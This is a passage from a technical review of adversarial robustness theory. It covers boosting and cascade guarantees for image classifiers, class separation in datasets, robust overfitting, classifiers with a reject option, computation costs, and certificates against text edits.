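With a budget of 12,000 passes through the network per image, the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks when the limit was on the largest pixel change, on 12 when it was on straight-line distance, and on all 13 when it was on the sum of the pixel changes. The differences are small for the largest pixel change, which most robustness research uses. AutoAttack averaged 99.2% there and the new suite 99.6%. The largest gap was for straight-line distance on one ImageNet network, where AutoAttack scored 93.7% and the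 new suite 98.4%.

The comparison somewhat favours the new suites because the standard comes from the same pool of attacks as they do, and AutoAttack is not in that pool. AutoAttack also gives a result at only one radius per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten radii and interpolated linearly between the results, which may make it look weaker than it is.

The choice of radius affects the rankings more. When Scionis and colleagues tested radii other than the leaderboard's, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places with perturbations measured by straight-line distance, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two places with perturbations measured by the largest pixel change. A network that ranks first at 8/255 may therefore not rank first at 4/255 or 16/255.

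For single networks under the usual limit, AutoAttack appears to be close to the best known attacks. There is less evidence that this holds for boosted ensembles. The 30 networks in the study include neither MRBoost nor BARRE, and the published figures for those two come from 20-step PGD and from an attack that BARRE's designers wrote. Earlier ensembles lost far more than two to five points under attacks adapted to them.

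## Do real data and trained networks meet the assumptions?

In the usual image datasets, the classes appear to lie far enough apart for some classifier to have zero robust error, as the theory assumes. Trained networks meet the assumptions about the learner less well. Outside CIFAR-10, their natural error is usually above the limit for β-RoBoost, and in one closely related experiment, networks adversarially trained on only the most difficult images learned almost nothing.

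### How far apart the classes are

Robust realizability requires images of different classes to be more than 2γ apart, because otherwise the adversary could turn two images from different classes into the same image.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues prove the converse in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The proof uses a classifier that answers with the class of the nearest possible example. If the adversary moves a cat picture by at most γ, it is still more than γ from every dog picture, so the classifier still answers "cat".

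They then measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual radius γ | Distance needed, 2γ | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
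| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, and MNIST would pass even at the larger radius of 0.3. Blum and colleagues cite these measurements as evidence that robust realizability holds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes, and adding classes can only shrink the distance to the nearest image with a different label. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also well separated, but it measures distances between features that networks extract from the images, so its result is weak evidence about changes to pixels.

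The figures leave out a few images. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels and another that is mostly noise, so Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training images. If the duplicates were included, the smallest distance between differently labeled images would be zero, and no classifier could have zero robust error. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

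Yang and colleagues also note that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. A larger sample can only lower the smallest distance, and the earlier example of boosting from 10% to 90% used about two million images. A few exceptions would hardly matter to a single network, but filtering can concentrate them. Suppose 0.1% of the data breaks the rule and no network covers any of it. By the last of thirty rounds, these exceptions make up about 2% of the remaining data, and the learner's guarantee does not apply to such a distribution.

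Separation also shows only that some robust classifier exists, but the theorems for robust empirical risk minimizers (RERMs) need one in the class under study. Yang and colleagues constructed networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of these datasets, so networks can represent such classifiers, but this does not show that training can find them.

### Perturbed images that mislead people

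A small change to the pixels can change what a person sees. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 perturbed images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

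By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The others showed no clear object.

This count is rough. The three people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly, and their average on the originals was 25% higher. They still misread more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack may not account for all 727. On the other hand, nobody checked whether other perturbations could mislead people on the 7,371 images where the attack failed.

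These results are compatible with the measured distances. A horse photograph can be far from every deer photograph in the dataset, yet within 8/255 of an artificial image that looks like a deer. The assumption still holds for such images, and the nearest-class classifier still has zero robust error, but it must label the artificial image "horse" even though most people see a deer.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images. The theorems allow any perturbation sets, so U(x) could exclude images that no longer show the original object, but someone would first have to define U(x) precisely enough for a booster to check it.

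The study tested only a radius of 8/255. At 4/255 the adversary would presumably mislead people less often. But a barely robust learner for γ = 4/255 has to be stable at 8/255, so it must give the same answer for an original image and its perturbed versions, even some that people read differently from the original.

### Natural error

When α-Boost follows β-RoBoost, the learner's natural error must be at most β/6, which is 1.7% for β = 0.1, 5% for β = 0.3 and 8.3% for β = 0.5. Even a learner that is stable on all of the data (β = 1) must misclassify no more than 16.7% of it.

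*VanillaBench* reports that the ten most robust networks on each RobustBench list have an average natural error of 6.4% on CIFAR-10, 25.1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and 22.1% on ImageNet. A network with an error of 22.1% or 25.1% fails the β/6 condition whatever its β.

Robust training accounts for part of this. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the list are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. But even the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in the comparison has a natural error of 9.0%, which would be too high unless β were at least 54%.

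The condition concerns stability at 2γ, so for a target radius of 4/255 the relevant results are those at 8/255. Papers usually report robust accuracy instead of β, but by the earlier inequality, β is at most the robust accuracy plus the natural error. This bound holds even if the attack missed some perturbations, because the true robust accuracy cannot be higher than the measured one.

The table applies this bound to Bartoldson and colleagues' network and five others. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues took image classifiers trained without an adversary and trained them adversarially on new tasks. The figures below are for ConvNeXt, trained first on unaltered images and then with a radius that rises gradually to 8/255.

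| Task | Natural error | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | β at most | Natural error permitted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.3% | 73.7% | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 15.0% | 41.8% | 56.8% | 9.5% |
| Cars | 14.4% | 35.9% | 50.3% | 8.4% |
| Aircraft | 25.0% | 28.8% | 53.8% | 9.0% |
| Birds | 19.3% | 24.3% | 43.6% | 7.3% |
| Dogs | 31.1% | 9.8% | 40.8% | 6.8% |

Only the CIFAR-10 network can meet the condition. If its β is as high as its robust accuracy under attack, the limit is 12.3%, about twice its natural error. But β-RoBoost is hardly needed here, because α-Boost could start from this network directly. The network appears to be robust on well over half of the data at 8/255, and therefore at 4/255 too.

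The dog-breed network, with a robust accuracy of 9.8%, comes closest to the kind of learner β-RoBoost is meant for, but its natural error is more than four times the highest possible limit.

The doubled radius makes the condition harder to meet. On the five tasks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, moving from 4/255 to 8/255 raised ConvNeXt's natural error by 3.3 to 9.5 percentage points. Small networks, which would take less compute to train over hundreds of boosting rounds, also have high natural errors. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods for training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with natural errors of 18.1% and 18.9%. Both are above 16.7%, so the condition would fail whatever the value of β.

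### Training on what is left

These figures all come from complete datasets, but a barely robust learner must meet its guarantee on the examples that remain in each round. Blum and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether adversarial training can do this. An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that it can.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack during training. They then trained new 18-layer networks on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random images or the 10,000 hardest, with equal numbers from each class. Networks trained on the hardest images stayed close to 10% robust accuracy on the test set, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer did not help. Training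 on the hardest SVHN images gave the same result.

Networks trained in the ordinary way on the hardest images had some accuracy on unaltered test images, so those images contained useful information. The problem arose only with strong adversarial training and grew worse as the radius increased, which is a bad sign for a method that trains at 2γ.

The experiment differs from a round of β-RoBoost in two ways that could make the outlook better:

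- Liu and colleagues tested on all kinds of image, whereas β-RoBoost needs success only on images like the leftover ones. If the hardest images make up a fifth of the test set, an overall robust accuracy of 10% would allow up to 50% on those, although nothing suggests that it was so high.
- Their ranking depends on the labels, and some of the hardest images have wrong ones. The filter in β-RoBoost ignores labels, so it would remove a clear picture of a horse with the label "deer" if the first network was stable there.

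Ambiguous pictures would remain, however, and the learner would have to classify nearly all of them correctly.

Using a different network in later rounds would probably not make the leftover images much easier. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings from an 18-layer and a 34-layer network and found that an image's position differed by only 3 to 4 percentiles on average, compared with about 33 for two unrelated rankings.

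Wong and colleagues' 2018 certified cascades offer more encouraging evidence. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of test images whose first certified answer was correct was nearly ten percentage points higher than with a single network. The certificates did not hold for the cascade as a whole, but the gain suggests that later networks made progress on filtered data. However, they did so at γ instead of 2γ, and with a natural error far above the β/6 limit.

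How well adversarial training works can also depend heavily on the task. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained ConvNeXt at a radius of 8/255 from the start, it correctly classified 59.9% of unaltered Caltech images but only 1.6% of unaltered aircraft images. When they raised the radius gradually instead, the aircraft figure rose to 75.0%. A failure on filtered data might likewise come from the training method, and a better method could then improve the result. But the theorem assumes a learner that works on every filtered distribution without such adjustments, or one that makes them automatically.

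### Adversarial training in place of an RERM

The 2026 bagging theorems and the 2019 boosting construction need an exact RERM. In practice, adversarial training has to replace it, and the trained network can do worse on new data as training gets closer to an exact RERM.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. Changing the network's size did not prevent it, and no other single remedy improved much on early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out images.

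Robust overfitting is consistent with the theorems, because a single RERM can fail no matter how much data there is. But it makes the theorems' conditions harder to meet.

*Bagging.* Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof requires voters with no robust errors on their training examples, but a network whose training is stopped early still makes many. Longer training removes some of these errors but makes each voter less robust on new data. In theory, a vote can be robust even when its voters are not, so overfitted networks might still form a better ensemble than early-stopped ones. The theory doesn't guarantee this for deep networks, because their VC dimension d is too high. It bounds the number of vulnerable examples by 60d, which is informative for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images only if d is below about 830, and networks with millions of parameters far exceed that.

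*α-Boost.* An overfitted network can easily pass the booster's check on the training set and still be robust on less than half of new data, as the CIFAR-10 network was at the end of training. The booster would then lower the weights of examples that the network has memorized. Raising the weights of the other examples may also cause problems, because Liu and colleagues found that networks fit the easy images first and that robust test error rises later, while they are fitting the hard ones. The successful remedies they studied all avoid fitting the hard images closely, whereas boosting emphasizes them.

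The theoretical algorithm, β-RoBoost, filters fresh examples, so memorization of earlier examples cannot distort the filtering. The procedure that Blum and colleagues suggest for neural networks filters the training images themselves. If the first network has become robust on nearly all of them, few remain to train the second, even though the first is still not robust on much of the new data. Filtering images that the first network has not trained on would avoid this problem but requires more data. Image generators could supply some of it, since Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different synthetic images.

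### Must the permitted natural error shrink with β?

Blum and colleagues left this question open. In the variant of the column example described earlier, a natural error just above β/2 makes boosting impossible. This suggests that the answer is yes, at least for a booster that has to work with every barely robust learner.

When the natural error is between β/6 and β/2, the existing method still works but needs more calls. If the Caltech network's β is 41.8%, equal to its measured robust accuracy, and later rounds go equally well, wrong answers add at most 15.0%/41.8% = 35.9% to the cascade's robust error. After ten rounds the uncovered share is 0.4%, so the total is at most 36.3%, which is low enough for α-Boost to start from. The dog-breed network fails even this weaker condition, because its natural error of 31.1% is more than half of its largest possible β.

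The limit of β/2 applies when nothing is known about the learner except β and its natural error. In the column example, the mistakes do as much harm as possible because the learner gives all three points of a column the same wrong label, so the selective classifier outputs that label instead of abstaining. A neural network may make many of its mistakes close to its decision boundary, where the selective classifier abstains and a later network can still give the right answer.

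The β-RoBoost proof also works if the natural error is replaced by a smaller quantity, the share of examples on which an adversary can make the selective classifier give a wrong answer. Suppose a network has β = 30% and a natural error of 20%, four times the β/6 limit. If the selective classifier abstains everywhere within γ of three quarters of the misclassified images, it can give a wrong answer on only 5% of the data, which is exactly the limit. Published natural errors include any misclassified images around which the selective classifier always abstains, so some networks in the table may be closer to meeting the condition than they appear.

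## What does a proved guarantee leave uncovered in a deployed system?

Suppose every premise holds and a cascade's robust error is at most 9.2%, as in the earlier example. This bound applies to a random example from the training distribution, which an adversary then alters within U(x). It doesn't cover alterations outside U(x), inputs an attacker picks, or data from a new source. It also doesn't account for the computation the cascade needs or the harm a refusal can do.

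### Perturbations outside U(x)

A guarantee for one perturbation set can imply very little about another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a classifier is robust when each value can change by up to 8/255, it is also robust to every perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255. The guarantee doesn't cover all longer perturbations, because they can change a single value by more than 8/255. Wong and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 cascades for Euclidean perturbations to withstand lengths of up to 36/255. A guarantee at that length covers simultaneous changes to all values only up to 36/255 divided by √3,072, or about 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

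Shifts and rotations fall even further outside the changes a guarantee covers. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change which digit a person reads, but it can change pixel values at the edge of a stroke by nearly 1, while the usual limits for MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3.

Trained networks do not make up for this on their own. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that robust networks usually do poorly against kinds of perturbation they were not trained on. Researchers have tried new loss functions, larger networks, ensembles, and training on several kinds of perturbation at once. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), all of these bring only limited gains, and larger networks and ensembles take too much computation to be practical.

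The theorems allow any perturbation set, so U(x) could include several kinds of perturbation. For a cascade, though, the barely robust learner must withstand the doubled set, which can include combinations that the adversary can never use. Suppose the adversary may either rotate an image by up to 10 degrees or change its pixels by up to γ, but not both. The doubled set contains rotations of up to 20 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2γ. It also contains images that differ from x by both a rotation of up to 10 degrees and a pixel change of up to γ, because rotating x and changing the other image's pixels can produce the same input.

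### When nobody can write down U(x)

People usually want robustness to changes that look natural or go unnoticed, but nobody has an exact description of that set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a learner can do if it can access this set only through an attack. Their strongest version assumes a perfect attack, which takes a classifier and an example and either returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

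They prove that a class is robustly learnable in this way for every perturbation set exactly when it has an online learner that makes a bounded number of mistakes. The smallest such bound is the Littlestone dimension.

The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. For threshold classifiers on a line with 1,024 possible thresholds, an opponent can force the learner to make ten mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring each answer wrong, which halves the range each time. On a continuous line the halving never ends, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1 in both cases. Attacks alone are therefore not enough to learn even this simple class for every perturbation set.

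When the Littlestone dimension L is finite, one method runs the attack on each training example and gives every successful perturbation to the online learner. It needs on the order of L examples and L² calls to the attack. The amount of data another method needs depends only on d and d*, but its number of calls was exponential in those dimensions. Montasser reports that his bagging result makes the number of calls L times a polynomial in d and d*.

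A perfect attack is generally intractable, and its programmer would still have to specify U(x). With an imperfect attack such as projected gradient descent, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error only against future attacks by the same program, and only if that program does not adapt.

They also consider a system that keeps learning after deployment. Every successful attack reveals a perturbation, which the system uses to update its classifier. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the limit on the online learner's mistakes also limits the number of successful attacks. In the example with 1,024 thresholds, there can be at most ten. However, the operator has to notice each attack afterwards and find out the correct label.

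### Inputs that an attacker picks

Robust error is a probability over random examples, so a bound on it does not apply when an attacker chooses the original input. If the cascade's robust error is the full 9.2%, an attacker who can test inputs on a copy of the cascade needs to try about eleven on average to find one that can be made to fail. The attacker can then send that input every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that this attack works against any classifier that makes even one error and must always answer.

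Real attackers also may not limit themselves to small perturbations. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of spammers who got explicit images past automatic filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

The data can also change without an attacker. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. *Generalist++* (2025) gives blurring and changes in brightness as examples of natural shifts that can mislead a network.

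A small shift in the data weakens the guarantee without voiding it. If the deployed data differ from the training data by a total variation distance of t, which is the smallest share of examples one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other, the robust error rises by at most t, and it can rise by that much. Suppose night photographs make up 9% of the training data and the cascade is wrong on all of them. It can still meet its 9.2% bound, but if night photographs make up half of the images after deployment, its robust error is at least 50%.

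*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to common synthetic distortions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural shifts, so testing on synthetic distortions gives limited reassurance. The boosting theorem applies to any distribution that meets its premises, so retraining on labelled data from the new source would restore the guarantee. In the case described earlier, that could take up to 12 million labelled examples.

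### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the perturbation set and let the classifier refuse to answer. Their learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An adversary who knows h then takes a batch of n inputs and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner sees the altered batch, without labels, before it decides which inputs to answer.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

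1. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet refused.
2. If there is one, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and search again.
3. If there is none, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

The proof that errors are rare is by contradiction. Suppose that when the algorithm stops, the inputs h answers incorrectly make up more than a fraction ε of the batch. The true classifier is in the class, agrees with h on the training examples, and disagrees with it on those errors. The search in step 1 would have found it or another such classifier, so the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument works however the adversary chose the batch.

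Rejectron never refuses a training example, so by a VC argument it refuses few fresh inputs from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share it refuses is at most

(1/n) × [ (2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ].

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, the bounds are:

| Training examples, and inputs in the batch | Errors, at most | Refusals of ordinary inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 17% |
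| 10,000 | 5% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With 10,000 examples, lowering the error bound from 17% to 5% raises the bound on refusals to more than half of ordinary inputs. To keep errors and refusals both below ε, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithms, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this many are necessary in the worst case. Bagging against a known perturbation set needs only on the order of d/ε examples.

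The refusal bound applies only to inputs the adversary leaves unchanged. If the adversary replaces half of the batch, Rejectron may also refuse all the replaced inputs. Refusing them is sometimes right, because nobody can predict labels for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when no classifier is perfect. If the best classifier in the class has error η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and refusal rate will both be below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that bound is 5%.

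Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. Half of the test set consisted of ordinary letters. For the other half, they took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier with a reject option, rejected 24.04% of inputs and had an error rate of 76.78%. That error rate must be for the near-copies alone, because SelectiveNet almost never misclassified an ordinary letter. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' own method, which trains one classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, could keep both errors and rejections low. But the test favours this method, because eight groups of 3,000 near-identical images are easy to spot in a batch.

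Because the approach needs a batch of inputs, it can't be used where a single input requires an immediate answer. A filter for offensive images could still run once a day and flag the images it refuses. Montasser cites later work, some of it from 2026, that extends the approach to adversarial inputs arriving in a sequence.

### What a refusal costs

The 9.2% bound includes up to 4.2 percentage points of missing answers and up to 5 of wrong ones, and the difference may matter a great deal to an operator. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a self-driving car refuses to classify a speed-limit sign. Somebody may then have to take over, and whether that is better or worse than a wrong speed limit depends on the system.

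Many studies of classifiers with a reject option count every refusal of a perturbed input as a success. Chen and colleagues show that this can hide refusals of images that have barely changed. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.4, a method called CCAT refused only 1.82% of unaltered images and had 75.50% robust accuracy by that count. Yet an attacker could make it refuse 99.30% of the test images with changes no larger than 0.02, one twentieth of the permitted size.

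They propose charging for refusals, with a higher charge for smaller perturbations, and they prove how much a classifier with two labels can gain. Start from any classifier f and refuse every input within rγ of its decision boundary, for some r between 0 and 1. Count a refusal as an error only if the perturbation is at most aγ. The resulting error is at most the robust error of f at radius

max { (a + r)γ, (1 − r)γ }.

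Suppose, for example, that every input is correctly classified and at least 0.75γ from the boundary. With r = 1/4, the new classifier answers correctly under every perturbation up to γ/2, and beyond that it either answers correctly or refuses. The cascade's selective classifier corresponds to r = 1. To answer every perturbation up to γ (a = 1), it needs f to be robust at 2γ, the same doubled radius as before.

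A similar problem arises if users accept only answers with a valid certificate for the whole cascade. The check described earlier requires some network to have a certificate at radius 2γ around the received input. The adversary may already have moved that input by γ, so the check is guaranteed to succeed only if the network is stable at radius 3γ around the original. A barely robust learner is guaranteed to provide stability only at 2γ, so the theorem does not rule out an adversary making the check fail on every input.

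### The computation per input

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certify ImageNet classifiers by randomized smoothing. They run the network 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to compute the certificate, and certify 70.06% of images at a straight-line radius of 0.14. At 2,000 runs per network, an input that passes through all thirty networks of the earlier cascade would need 60,000 runs. That would take about 66 seconds at the speed Park and colleagues cite, 100,000 runs in about 110 seconds.

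The average is lower, at most 9.6 networks or about 19,000 runs per example, because at most 90% of random examples reach the second network, 81% the third, and so on. This bound holds even if an adversary perturbs the examples, because a network that covers an example answers on all its perturbations. However, an attacker who chooses the inputs can make sure that no network covers any of them. Each input would then use all 60,000 runs and get no answer.

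The combination with α-Boost takes far more computation. Its 7,974 networks could require almost 16 million runs for one image, which would take nearly five hours at the same speed.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by training a substitute for the certificate that needs only one run besides the 50 for the label. It approved 56.11% of the images. The guarantee, however, holds only on average, with at most 5% of future inputs approved even though a perturbation has changed their label. In a cascade, each network would add its own 5%, so the total for thirty networks would exceed 100%. The guarantee also requires the original inputs to come from the same distribution as the data used to set up the substitute, so it too fails if an attacker picks them.

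### What would U(x) be for text?

Balls of radius γ do not suit text, because words are discrete and an edit can change the text's length. Recent certificates instead measure a perturbation by the number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025), designed for language models, counts replaced tokens (words or pieces of words), so its guarantee does not cover inserting even one word. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts characters replaced, inserted or deleted. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, a method that adapts Lipschitz certificates to such edits.

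*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts randomized smoothing to insertions, deletions and replacements. Before each run, its classifier deletes each token with probability q instead of adding noise. Suppose an adversary has replaced k tokens. If the same positions are deleted from the original and altered texts, then with probability q^k all the replaced tokens are deleted and the remaining texts are identical. The probability of the original answer can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^k. With q = 90% and an original probability of 95%, five replacements leave it at 54% or more, so the answer does not change, but six could lower it to 48%. Deleting 90% of the tokens leaves only two of a 20-token sentence on average, so *AdaptDel* varies q with the length of the text.

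They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a gain of that size corresponds to allowing only about five more token replacements.

The boosting theorems would apply to such edit-based sets, but two of their requirements become hard to meet. If the adversary may delete one word from a message, a 20-word message has at most 20 perturbations. But a selective classifier that receives a 20-word message must check every message that one deletion could have turned into it, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about a million. Robust realizability can also fail, since "the film is good" and "the film is not good" are one insertion apart and need different labels. A complete paraphrase, by contrast, keeps the meaning but may be dozens of edits away.

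These certificates are also limited to classifiers. They could apply to a language model that sorts messages into permitted and forbidden ones, but an open-ended reply has no single label that should stay the same when the prompt is perturbed. Users may also write a prompt from scratch instead of perturbing an existing one.
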